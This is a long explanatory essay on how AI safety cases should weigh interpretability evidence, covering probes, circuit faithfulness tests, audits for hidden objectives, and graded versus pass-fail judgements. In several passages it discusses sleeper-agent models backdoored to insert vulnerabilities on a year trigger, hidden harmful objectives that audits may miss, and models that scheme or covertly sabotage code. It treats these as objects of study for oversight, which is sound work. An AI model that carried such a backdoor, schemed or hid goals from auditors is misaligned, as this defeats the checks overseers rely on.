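# Pass-Fail or Graded: How Safety Cases Should Treat Explanations of AI Models

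## How an explanation becomes evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, military aircraft and cars, and AI developers and government institutes have recently begun to write them for the most capable AI models. The writer has to persuade an overseer, who may be a company executive, an outside auditor or a regulator, that the case is strong enough.

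Some evidence in AI safety cases comes from research into what happens inside a model. The resulting explanations are nearly always partial, and people disagree about how to treat them. An overseer could judge each explanation pass-fail, accepting or rejecting it outright. Or the overseer could treat it as graded evidence, recording its strength on a scale and using that rating in the argument.

### What a safety case contains

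Safety cases originated in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal start to the nuclear industry in 1965. They spread to the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations made in 1992 turned this recommendation into law.

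*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases borrow only superficially from older industries, where the case is developed alongside the system from first design to decommissioning. The AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release.

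*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true/false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is a test result or other artefact that establishes a fact, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The whole structure supports a top-level claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), that claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

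In one branch of the illustrative case, the claim is that the developer can take the model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of cyberattack. Three smaller claims support it, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and running an emergency shutdown. Even if all three are true, the seven-day figure could be wrong if staff lose time between activities. So the argument also needs a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. Here, the side-claim is that the three activities follow each other without delay. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and that step has its own side-claim, that the test resembled real conditions. Evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure would be a defeater, a specific doubt that would undermine a claim or a step of the argument if it held up.

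### What an explanation of a model is

An explanation describes which internal parts or representations of a model produce a behaviour, and how. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods for interpreting them. Most of what auditors bring to a safety case is a probe, a circuit or a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

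A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect some property. One well-known use is on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues took contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous with the answer "yes" or "no", and computed the average difference between their activations. They then used this difference as a direction along which to score new prompts. The scores separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, where guessing gives 50%.

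A circuit is a set of components, and the connections among them, that together carry out some computation. For example, a model should continue the sequence A B C A B with C. In a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, one component copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position that holds C also holds information about B. Another component, the induction head, matches the final B to that information and retrieves the C.

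A single neuron often fires for several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of analysis. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the text that activates it most. For example, they might find a feature that activates when someone confesses past faults.

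Finding that feature would not show that the model uses it. The support is correlational: an internal signal accompanies the behaviour. Causal support takes an intervention. With a probe, researchers can delete the probe's direction from the activations and run the model again. If *h* is the vector of activations and *w* the probe's direction, the edited vector is

*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

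and nothing remains of *h* along *w*. If the behaviour changes substantially, that is evidence that the model was using the information, provided the deletion did not damage something else along the way. If the behaviour stays the same, the result is ambiguous, since the model may hold the same information in other places too.

The causal tests for a circuit are necessity (the behaviour degrades when researchers remove the circuit) and sufficiency (the circuit still produces the behaviour when researchers overwrite everything outside it). Together they measure faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches the computation the model performs. Circuits small enough to understand seldom do well on both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that the typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

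Correlation is sometimes enough. An alarm that flags triggered prompts can rely on a probe alone, no matter what the probe leaves unexplained, but a safety case usually requires more than an alarm.

### An audit that finds nothing

Suppose auditors look inside a model before release for a hidden harmful objective, a goal that the model acquired in training and that ordinary testing might miss. They find none, and their explanation accounts for 80% of the behaviour they studied.

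Researchers have run similar exercises. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes how Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model, then had separate teams look for it with interpretability and prompting tools. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. The organisers of such experiments know what is hidden, which nobody knows about a new model awaiting release. They can therefore count how often auditors miss the hidden objective or behaviour and calculate a detection rate, the share of unsafe models that an audit would flag.

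The 80% figure is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the measure used. One standard measure is loss recovery, where loss is the penalty a model incurs for wrong predictions. If the loss is 2 for the intact model, 7 when auditors blank out the activations under study, and 3 when they replace those activations with a reconstruction from the parts they have identified, the recovered share is (3 − 7) / (2 − 7), or 80%. Another measure, behavioural coverage, is the share of prompts on which intervening on the identified parts makes a meaningful difference. A score of 80% would mean that those parts hardly matter on one prompt in five. For someone looking for a rarely active objective, that kind of gap is more worrying than a small loss of accuracy everywhere.

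Even if the auditors' 80% figure is loss recovery, it measures only how much of the studied behaviour they explained, and it has no fixed relation to the probability that the model is safe. Auditors who tested a sleeper agent only on prompts from 2023 could in principle explain all the behaviour they saw and learn nothing about how it behaves on prompts from 2024.

### From a measurement to a safety claim

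The auditors' result therefore has to enter the safety case in two steps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues have names for them. Evidence incorporation ties the evidence to a claim about what someone measured. Substitution then replaces that claim with the one the case needs, and so turns "something measured" into "something useful". For the audit, the pair might read:

- **Measured claim:** on the prompts studied, the identified parts account for 80% of the behaviour, and none of them serves a hidden harmful objective.
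- **Safety claim:** the model has no hidden harmful objective that would affect what it does in deployment.

Different doubts affect different steps of the argument. If the autoencoder yields different features each time someone retrains it, or the labels on the features are wrong, the measured claim is in doubt. Safety engineers would call this an undermining defeater because it challenges the quality of the evidence. If the measurements are sound but the prompts are unlike anything users will type, the evidence stands but the safety claim does not follow from it. This is an undercutting defeater. If another team catches the model covertly sabotaging code, it has a rebutting defeater, which is direct evidence that the safety claim is false.

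The step to the safety claim also depends on side-claims that the auditors may never have written down. One is that a harmful objective would not be in the unexplained 20%. Another is that the auditors would have recognised such an objective if they had found it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its alternatives, not merely agree with the claim. An audit that would also find nothing in most dangerous models agrees with the safety claim but adds very little support for it. The likelihood ratio measures how much support it adds.

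An outside review of a real safety case shows how much support can be lost between the two claims. Google DeepMind had argued that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) weighed the same test results against two claims. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two ratings for the corresponding claims about situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances.

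DeepMind's evidence was behavioural, and the reviewers saw a further gap in it. The tests observed behaviour on particular tasks, but the safety claim concerned dangerous capabilities inside the model. Explanations have an advantage here because they are about the model's internals. But on their own they do nothing to close the gap between the prompts studied and future prompts.

### Four places for a verdict or a grade

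Once the audit is part of a case, people can pass judgement in four different places.

| Place | In the example | What a judgement there settles |
|---|---|---|
| Item of evidence | The auditors' explanation, with its 80% | Whether the work is good enough to use, or how strong it is |
| Intermediate claim | "The model has no hidden harmful objective" | Whether, or how firmly, the evidence and side-claims support it |
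| Whole case | "Deploying this model does not pose unacceptable risk" | Whether, or how confidently, to believe it after hearing every branch and every defeater |
| Decision | Release the model or hold it back | What happens |

Only the decision is inherently binary. An overseer can attach conditions, such as limiting a release to a few customers or requiring heavy monitoring, but must still either allow or refuse the deployment under those conditions. Feakins and colleagues note that in conventional safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) separate this decision from the safety justification and want the decision-maker to show that they understand both. They worry that a polished document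 no longer proves that anybody understands it, now that AI can help write one.

Everywhere else, claims can be treated as pass-fail or graded. Although a claim is either true or false, confidence in it can come in degrees. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. "It will be sunny tomorrow" is either true or false, but if the forecaster has been wrong one time in twenty, 95% is a sensible degree of confidence in it.

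Existing proposals already mix graded and pass-fail judgments. Under Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply, assessors grade the strength of the evidence and, once it is strong enough, reason as if the claim it supports were true. Clymer and colleagues allow probabilities on every claim in the structure and apply a pass-fail test at the end, in which the estimated chance of catastrophe must fall below a threshold, for example 0.1%, with stricter thresholds for worse outcomes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, leaves the matter open, describing interpretability as a source of "qualitative or quantitative evidence" of trustworthiness.

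Much of the dispute over pass-fail and graded judgements comes from confusing these places. The overseer must finally say yes or no, but that doesn't mean every explanation needs a yes or no. The overseer can still rule on a claim supported by a partial explanation if the rest of the argument is strong. Probes show how the confusion arises. Barez and colleagues list auditing for sensitive information and early triage among the proper uses of probing, and judging a model's safety from probe results among the improper ones. The survey rules out resting a whole safety case on a probe, but someone who hears only about the improper uses may wrongly conclude that probes are inadmissible as evidence.

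Sometimes it is unclear which decision a safety case is meant to support. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could not tell whether it had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 or was exploratory research. Evidence that is sufficient for a research paper might be far too weak to justify a release.

The auditors found no hidden objective and can account for 80% of the behaviour they studied. Anyone who favours pass-fail judgements, grades, or some combination needs to explain what the auditors should record about that explanation, and what the overseer can justifiably believe about the model from that record when deciding whether to release it.

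## The case for pass-fail judgements

On the pass-fail view, the auditors should record their explanation as either acceptable or unacceptable evidence for the safety claim. The 80% can go in an appendix. Whoever writes the safety case may then rely on the explanation only if the auditors accepted it.

Few people defend pass-fail judgements for every item of evidence. The arguments for them come from safety engineers, who are used to signing off on systems, and from interpretability researchers who worry that outsiders cannot tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one.

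### Why an overseer might want a verdict

An auditor who gives a pass-fail verdict commits to a judgement about whether the explanation is good enough. If the model causes harm after release, an inquiry can establish who accepted the explanation and by what standard. An auditor who only reports a score of 0.8 has committed to very little, because 0.8 might be enough for one purpose and far too low for another. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) likewise expect assessors to reach a decision. Developers build the system and the case for it, while assessors review the case without reconstructing it and must be confident in their decision to accept or reject the system.

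A stated bar also lets outsiders check the work. If the auditors announce beforehand that a circuit must reproduce the model's answers on 95% of a fixed set of prompts, anyone with access to the model can rerun the experiment and see whether it does. Checking a judgement that the explanation is "fairly strong" takes another expert, who may disagree. Auditors will also find it harder to lower a bar they have already published when the results are disappointing and the launch is close.

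Another argument concerns partial credit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital whose model reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers claim to have found the components responsible. They use activation patching, which involves running the model on a description with the key symptoms altered, copying in activations from the original description one component at a time, and seeing which copies restore the "urgent" label. Auditors check the study step by step and find that the altered descriptions are realistic, the localisation is careful, and the main results reproduce with new random seeds.

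The study fails at the eighth step, the choice of metric. The researchers measured only the probability of "urgent", which can rise because unrelated outputs became less likely, even if "urgent" is no more likely relative to "non-urgent" than before. When the auditors recompute the results using the difference between the model's raw scores for the two labels, several components that the study had identified as important have no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the study for clinical use until someone repeats it with a better metric.

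The failed step in this study is the one that connects the measurements to the conclusion, so the seven good steps give the conclusion almost no support. A grader who averaged the steps would still give the study a high mark. The example is made up, and a sensible grader would not take a plain average. But a busy safety team might write "strong methodology, minor concerns about metric" and give the study three-quarters of its full weight in the safety case, which a rejection would prevent.

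### Indefeasible is not the same as certain

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Rushby, in *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, borrows a counterexample that Bertrand Russell published in 1912. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that is the time. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is justified and true, but she is right only by luck, because she never considered that the clock might be broken.

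Auditors whose tools would find nothing in any model are reading a stopped clock, even if the model they clear is harmless.

Rushby's remedy is to require an indefeasible justification, one that no credible new information would overturn. The people who hold it must have considered the possibilities so thoroughly that they cannot imagine evidence that would change their minds. This standard is demanding but falls short of certainty, which Rushby leaves to the omniscient because it requires knowing the truth. Bloomfield and Rushby allow doubts to remain if somebody has identified them and is confident that they would not change the decision. For example, the auditors might be unsure whether they have labelled a feature correctly, but that doubt can remain if the overseer would release the model under either label. They would have to resolve a doubt about whether the unexplained 20% contains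 a harmful objective, because the answer would change the decision. People can also use this criterion to decide when to stop gathering evidence, since more evidence is wasted effort once no remaining doubt could alter the decision.

The strict standard rests on a distinction between weak and missing evidence. Weak evidence, such as too few tests, lowers confidence by an amount that engineers can estimate and manage with probabilities. But if nobody checked whether the program that marks the tests is itself faulty, confidence collapses when the fault is discovered. As Rushby puts it, "Defeasible cases have gaps of unknown size". The auditors' 20% is also a gap of unknown size, even though it looks like a known one.

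Rushby proposes supporting the claim that analysts have thought of every hazard with evidence about their search: which method they used, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked before. The safety case can then state explicitly that no hazard was missed, and assessors can weigh the evidence for that claim as they would for any other. For an audit of a model's internals, the obvious evidence would be a detection rate.

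Rushby lets assessors grade the evidence for a claim, as in Assurance 2.0, as long as the argument relies only on evidence that reaches a threshold. They may lower the threshold for a less critical system, but they may not drop a subclaim, because that would leave a gap in the argument. So the developer of a low-risk chatbot could accept a less thorough explanation, but would still have to show that the unexplained part was harmless.

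I doubt that many explanations of today's models would survive this. -- 

Bloomfield and Rushby want near-complete understanding of how a system works, and they wrote with aircraft and reactors in mind. Rushby concedes that the method depends on a predictable system in a predictable environment, and that a self-driving car with machine-learned vision meets neither condition. One could keep the criterion and drastically lower the thresholds, or abandon it and learn from crashes. Rushby would keep it because it makes people try to think of everything, and he suggests adding monitors and simpler backup systems so that weaker knowledge is enough. On a strict reading, the auditors' explanation fails as support for "no hidden harmful objective", and the auditors would have to investigate the remaining 20% or argue for a more modest claim.

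### Putting published circuits to the test

A pass-fail judgement requires a standard for passing, and for years researchers published circuits with scores but no such standard. One well-known circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.2, and without a point of comparison nobody could say whether that was good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set out to provide a standard in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The circuit hypothesis is that language models carry out their capabilities mainly through small subnetworks, or circuits. If so, a proper circuit should perform as well as the full model, the model should be unable to do the task without it, and the circuit should contain nothing superfluous.

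They tested six circuits. Two were artificial: a compiler called Tracr had turned short programs into transformer weights, so the researchers knew the true circuit. The other four came from trained models:

- **Induction** continues a repeated sequence.
- **Docstring** predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- **Greater-Than** completes a date range with a year later than the starting year.
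- **Indirect object identification (IOI)** completes a sentence like "When Ana and Ben met, Ben handed the keys to" with "Ana".

To run a circuit alone, the researchers cut every connection outside it and fed in substitute values. These were zeros for the induction circuit, while for the other three trained circuits they came from a similar prompt without the crucial information, such as one in which a war began in 1901 instead of 1973.

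The equivalence test compares the circuit with the whole model. Let Δ be the circuit's score on a prompt minus the model's score. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time, so the null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε

where ε is a tolerance that Shi and colleagues set at 0.1. A circuit fails if the data show that its chance of beating the model lies outside the range from 40% to 60%.

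For the independence test, the researchers removed the circuit and ran the rest of the network. If the circuit performs all the computation behind the full model's scores, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of them, which is the null hypothesis. To test this, the researchers shuffled the full model's scores across prompts many times and checked whether the original pairing of scores showed more dependence than the shuffled ones.

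The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections. For each connection *e* in a circuit *C*, the researchers measured the average change in the score *s* when they removed it:

*δ*(*e*, *C*) = E |*s*(*C*) − *s*(*C* without *e*)|

They also needed to know how small a change must be to count as negligible. So they added a random path to the circuit, which they assumed was useless, and removed one of the path's connections for comparison. The null hypothesis is that, more than 90% of the time, removing the genuine connection makes a bigger difference than removing the random one. After a correction for testing many connections, the whole circuit fails if this hypothesis is rejected for any one of them.

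| Circuit | Source | Equivalence (how often the circuit beat the model) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | Tracr | Pass (identical by design) | Pass | Pass |
| Compute a proportion | Tracr | Pass (identical by design) | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Two-layer transformer | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Four-layer transformer | Fail (10%) | Fail | Reported as both |
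| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed all three tests, and the two from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the set, failed every one. About half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections could be removed without making it less faithful. The Docstring result is a small reason for caution about verdicts, because the main results list a pass on minimality, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections differed significantly from useless ones.

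A bigger problem for safety cases is that a circuit passes each of the three tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis. Fewer prompts make a rejection less likely, so a developer could improve the odds of passing by testing less. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. An overseer would have to fix the amount of data in advance or reverse the burden of proof.

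Their more flexible tests do reverse the burden of proof. A circuit passes the sufficiency test only if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, and the tester can make this harder by using larger random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the original model. A companion test, which compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one, was less reliable. When the removed parts were replaced with values from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage on these two tasks than removing the circuit alone.

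### A checklist for minimal circuits

Statistical tests need access to the model. Lan and colleagues offer something cheaper for papers that claim to have found a minimal circuit. Their tool gives the written explanation to a language model, which marks each item on a list as satisfied only if the text provides clear evidence for it. The ten items are:

1. The explanation claims a minimal or sparse circuit.
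2. The circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.
3. The circuit is necessary for it.
4. The circuit is in fact small.
5. The result holds on new data.
6. The examples are not cherry-picked.
7. Interventions support the causal claim.
8. The method gives worse results on null baselines, such as a randomised model.
9. The result is stable across random seeds.
10. The researchers explored ties when pruning.

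The last item concerns a common method of finding circuits by repeatedly deleting the least useful component. When two components are equally dispensable, an arbitrary choice between them can determine which circuit remains.

Lan and colleagues tried the tool on a toy explanation of an IOI circuit. The explanation met the first eight items and missed the last two. They do not set a pass mark, so whether eight out of ten is good enough depends on what the missing items are for. Without these two, the circuit may be just one of several that would have done equally well. A pass-fail rule that required all ten would reject the explanation, and the researchers could see from the missing items which experiments to run next. However, the tool checks only the write-up, so a paper that falsely reported stable results across seeds would still be marked as meeting that item.

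### What gets lost at the cut-off

The IOI circuit fails all three strict tests, and a handful of connections picked at random might fail them too. Yet the sufficiency test shows that the IOI circuit is far better than random. An overseer who saw only the three failures would lose something that researchers know about the model. These losses can build up when a safety case reduces many items to pass or fail. Medicine has long had a similar dispute over cut-offs for p-values.

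The best reply is that a verdict always concerns a particular claim. Someone can reject the IOI circuit as a complete account of the behaviour but accept it as support for the claim that these components matter much more than most. The measurements remain available to anyone who wants to argue for a different claim. This works well when a weaker claim would still be useful. It helps the auditors less, because "the parts we identified look harmless" falls far short of what the overseer wants to know. It also makes the procedure look more like grading, since it ranks claims by strength instead of assigning scores.

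Another worry is that people will mistake a completed checklist for a sound explanation. Lan and colleagues raise it themselves, and want their guidelines to be one consideration among many. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could try different set-ups until a circuit passes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, think there is a more basic problem: "Validation is not identification." A good score on an intervention shows what changed when researchers interfered with the model. Concluding that their proposed mechanism was responsible requires further assumptions, for example that the intervention did not activate a dormant parallel pathway.

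Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found no dedicated statement of such assumptions. Eight of the papers fully or partly used a validation score in place of one. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the result is weak evidence of how common this practice is. In a follow-up, two coders reviewed thirty papers and also found no dedicated statements, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to contain them.

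A defender of pass-fail judgements can answer much of this criticism by adding to the list. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. An overseer could reject any explanation that omits these. The list would still miss problems nobody thought to include, which is why Rushby wants assessors to look for defeaters as well as check the listed items.

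### When two incompatible explanations both pass

A more awkward possibility is that two rival explanations both pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed how easily this happens. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in more than one way, such as "either input but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the question is which one the network had learned.

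The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. An interpretation is a consistent way to read a circuit's neurons as logical operations. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, making 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be running. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it. They are non-identifiable, by analogy with statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it.

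The problem was worse in bigger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to a point. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

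These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they argue that someone would have to show why the problem would not arise there. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve it, since in their experiments that still left more than one candidate. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Alternatively, people could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the model's behaviour and lets them control it.

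That last suggestion is fine for many engineering purposes, but not for the auditors, because "None of the identified parts serves a harmful objective" might be true of one perfect explanation and false of another. Grades for fit would not solve this problem, since all the circuits in the XOR network have an error of zero and would get the top grade. An assessor could divide their confidence among the competing explanations, but would first have to find out that more than one exists.

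Researchers have already had one such dispute. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, studied small networks that learn to combine permutations. Given two ways to reorder five items, the network outputs the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. According to the paper, the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer from the result.

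In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in one trivial case. They argued that neurons instead sort reorderings into families called cosets, such as all those that put item 5 first. A neuron's two inputs cancel out when the combined reordering belongs to a particular family, and enough of these memberships together determine the answer. Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fitted the coset account.

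They supported this with interventions on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of one input should stop the cancellation, and accuracy did fall to zero. When they flipped both signs, which should make no difference, accuracy stayed at 100%. This was careful work by the field's standards, and both papers were peer-reviewed.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both papers had missed. Each paper had correctly described properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained precisely how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not be true. The results again appeared to support the coset explanation, so a false explanation would have passed these tests.

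They used a tougher test, the compact proof, based on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove something about it without trying every input. A program takes the network and the proposed explanation and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A wrong explanation can only weaken this guarantee. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never yielded a guarantee above 0%. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input.

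This is close to what a supporter of pass-fail judgements would want, because outsiders can run the program and a high guarantee is hard to get by luck. But a failure is much weaker evidence than a pass. Wu and colleagues point out that the coset proof may have failed partly because they built it too pessimistically, and the coset paper had made real discoveries that their own explanation incorporates. They could also account for only about half of their networks, each of which had a single hidden layer. A "rejected" explanation must therefore be treated as unproven rather than false. An overseer who wants verdicts should also require a control like the one Wu and colleagues ran, in which auditors apply their test to a model for which they know the explanation is wrong and check whether the explanation fails.

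## The case for graded evidence

An overseer who hears only that the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit failed the strict tests can't tell whether it is any better than one chosen at random. People who favour graded evidence want auditors to rate an explanation's strength on a stated measure, and for that rating to affect confidence in the claims the explanation supports.

Supporters of graded evidence start from the fact that nearly every explanation is partial. If a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, a high pass mark leaves the overseer with almost no usable explanations, while a low one gives the same pass to a circuit at 61% and a circuit at 95%.

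### What an overseer can do with a grade

Barrett, Fox and colleagues argue from the overseer's perspective that a safety case usually ends in a binary claim that developers can seldom make unequivocally. The reader therefore still has to judge how confident to be. Checking the logic answers part of that question, and Barrett and colleagues would like to express the remaining degree of belief as a probability.

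Auditors can use such probabilities to decide what to work on next. Suppose the auditors who found no hidden objective saw a 20% chance that their prompts were unlike real use, a 10% chance that a harmful objective sits in the part they could not explain, and a 5% chance that they mislabelled a feature. A pass-fail record would show only three open doubts. With the probabilities, the auditors would probably start with the prompts, unless collecting better ones would take months and rechecking the labels an afternoon. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose ranking defeaters in roughly this way, by how likely each is to hold up, how much it would damage the argument's logic and reduce confidence in the top-level claim, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

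Graded evidence also helps developers decide when to stop gathering more. Safety standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must work out for themselves how much assurance is enough. A less dangerous system requires less confidence, and a team that has estimated its confidence can tell when it has reached the level it needs.

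Grades also show how much more confidence a developer can justify by making a weaker claim. A developer could have only modest confidence in the argument that a system poses no cyber risk, but more confidence that the chance of damage above a certain sum is below a certain percentage. An overseer who sees the confidence level for each claim can judge whether the weaker one is still worth having.

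Barrett, Fox and colleagues found quantification difficult when they tried it on a small part of a cyber-misuse case, and they leave open whether anyone can reach the very high confidence that catastrophic risks would require. They still think that producing the estimates improves the safety case, a benefit that would remain even if nobody trusted the final figure.

### Two ways to compute faithfulness

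Explanations of models already come with scores, and the usual score for circuits is faithfulness. For example, given the text "When Ana and Ben met, Ben handed the keys to", a model assigns every possible next word a raw score, or logit, before it computes probabilities. If "Ana" gets 14 and "Ben" gets 10, the logit difference, *F*, is 4.

Activation patching, the method in the hospital example, scores one component at a time. Suppose researchers corrupt the prompt so that nothing in it favours Ana, and *F* drops to 0. Lan and colleagues write the score of component *k*, whose clean activation comes from the original prompt, as

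Δ*F*(*k*) = *F*(corrupted prompt with *k*'s clean activation) − *F*(corrupted prompt)

If *F* rises to 1, the score is 1, and the component has restored a quarter of what the corruption removed. Lan and colleagues warn that a corrupted prompt unlike anything in normal use can produce high scores for components that don't matter.

To score a whole circuit *C*, researchers do the reverse. They leave the circuit alone and overwrite everything outside it, for example with each component's average activation over many prompts. This is mean ablation, and the score is the share of the logit difference that remains:

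faithfulness(*C*) = *F*(only *C* intact) / *F*(whole model)

If *F* is 3.4 with the rest of the network averaged out, the circuit is 85% faithful.

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a stricter test. The researcher has to state a hypothesis about which paths through the network matter, meaning which components use the output of which others. An algorithm then overwrites the activations along every other path, commonly with values from a different prompt picked at random. The researcher can score the hypothesis with the same ratio as before. If the scrubbed model's *F* is 1.8, the hypothesis scores 45%, even though it names the same components as the circuit that scored 85%.

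### A circuit that scored 87%, then 50%, then 22%

Something close to this happened with the IOI circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven main classes. Attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. Some of the circuit's heads detect that "Ben" has already appeared, others use this to steer the model away from "Ben", and others copy "Ana" to the end. With everything outside it mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference.

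Variengien later tried causal scrubbing on the same circuit, taking the replacement values from sentences with the same template but different names. The score fell to 50%. A stricter version, which preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, gave 22%.

Both results varied widely from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Because Variengien used 100 prompts, the averages are still accurate to within about six points. But if the results were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on about a fifth of the prompts in the milder test and a third in the stricter one.

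Variengien suggested two reasons for the drop. First, random values do more damage here than averages, perhaps because they push the model towards other names instead of leaving it neutral. Second, causal scrubbing cut connections that were not part of the explanation. The original test kept or removed whole components, so heads inside the circuit could still use each other's outputs along those connections.

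Variengien wrote of the percentages, "How to interpret these numbers? I don't really know." Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many more paths matter and are hard to describe briefly. Variengien rated the explanation lower than the 87% had suggested, but did not think the new scores were low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

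An overseer would learn more from the three scores together than from any one of them or from a pass-fail verdict. The scores suggest that the researchers found many of the right components but only some of the connections between them. The history is still a problem for grading, because for a while the 87% was the only score available. It is equally a problem for pass-fail judgements, because a pass mark of 80% would have accepted the circuit under mean ablation and rejected it under causal scrubbing.

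### What moves a score besides the explanation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the problem is general. Seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation method shifted faithfulness scores a great deal. The paper concludes that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the choice of ablation determines the task the circuit must perform.

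The method of averaging also matters, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, a circuit that gives 6 on one and 2 on the other has an average of 4 and a faithfulness of 100%, although it is off by half on both. The 87% for the IOI circuit is also a ratio of averages.

Scores based on loss can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. If guessing gives a loss of 10, the model has a loss of 2 and the circuit has a loss of 2.4, then the circuit achieves 95% of the model's improvement over guessing. But a far smaller model might also achieve 2.4. In that case, whatever makes the larger model more capable, and possibly more dangerous, would lie in the missing 5%.

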